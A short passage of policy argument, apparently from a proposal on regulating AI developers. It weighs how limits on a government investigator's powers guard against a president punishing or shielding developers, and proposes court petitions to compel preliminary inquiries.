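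Limits on the investigator's powers are the most important safeguard against a president using it to punish a developer. It would be of little use for this if it could not fine anyone, had to show specific facts before opening a case, and needed a judge's approval to force entry. A president could more easily protect a favored developer, because the investigator would only have to do nothing. So a petitioner whose claim meets the legal standard should be able to ask a court to order the investigator to open a preliminary inquiry. The court could make the investigator send the preservation order and publish its reasons if it goes no further, but the court should not decide what happened.
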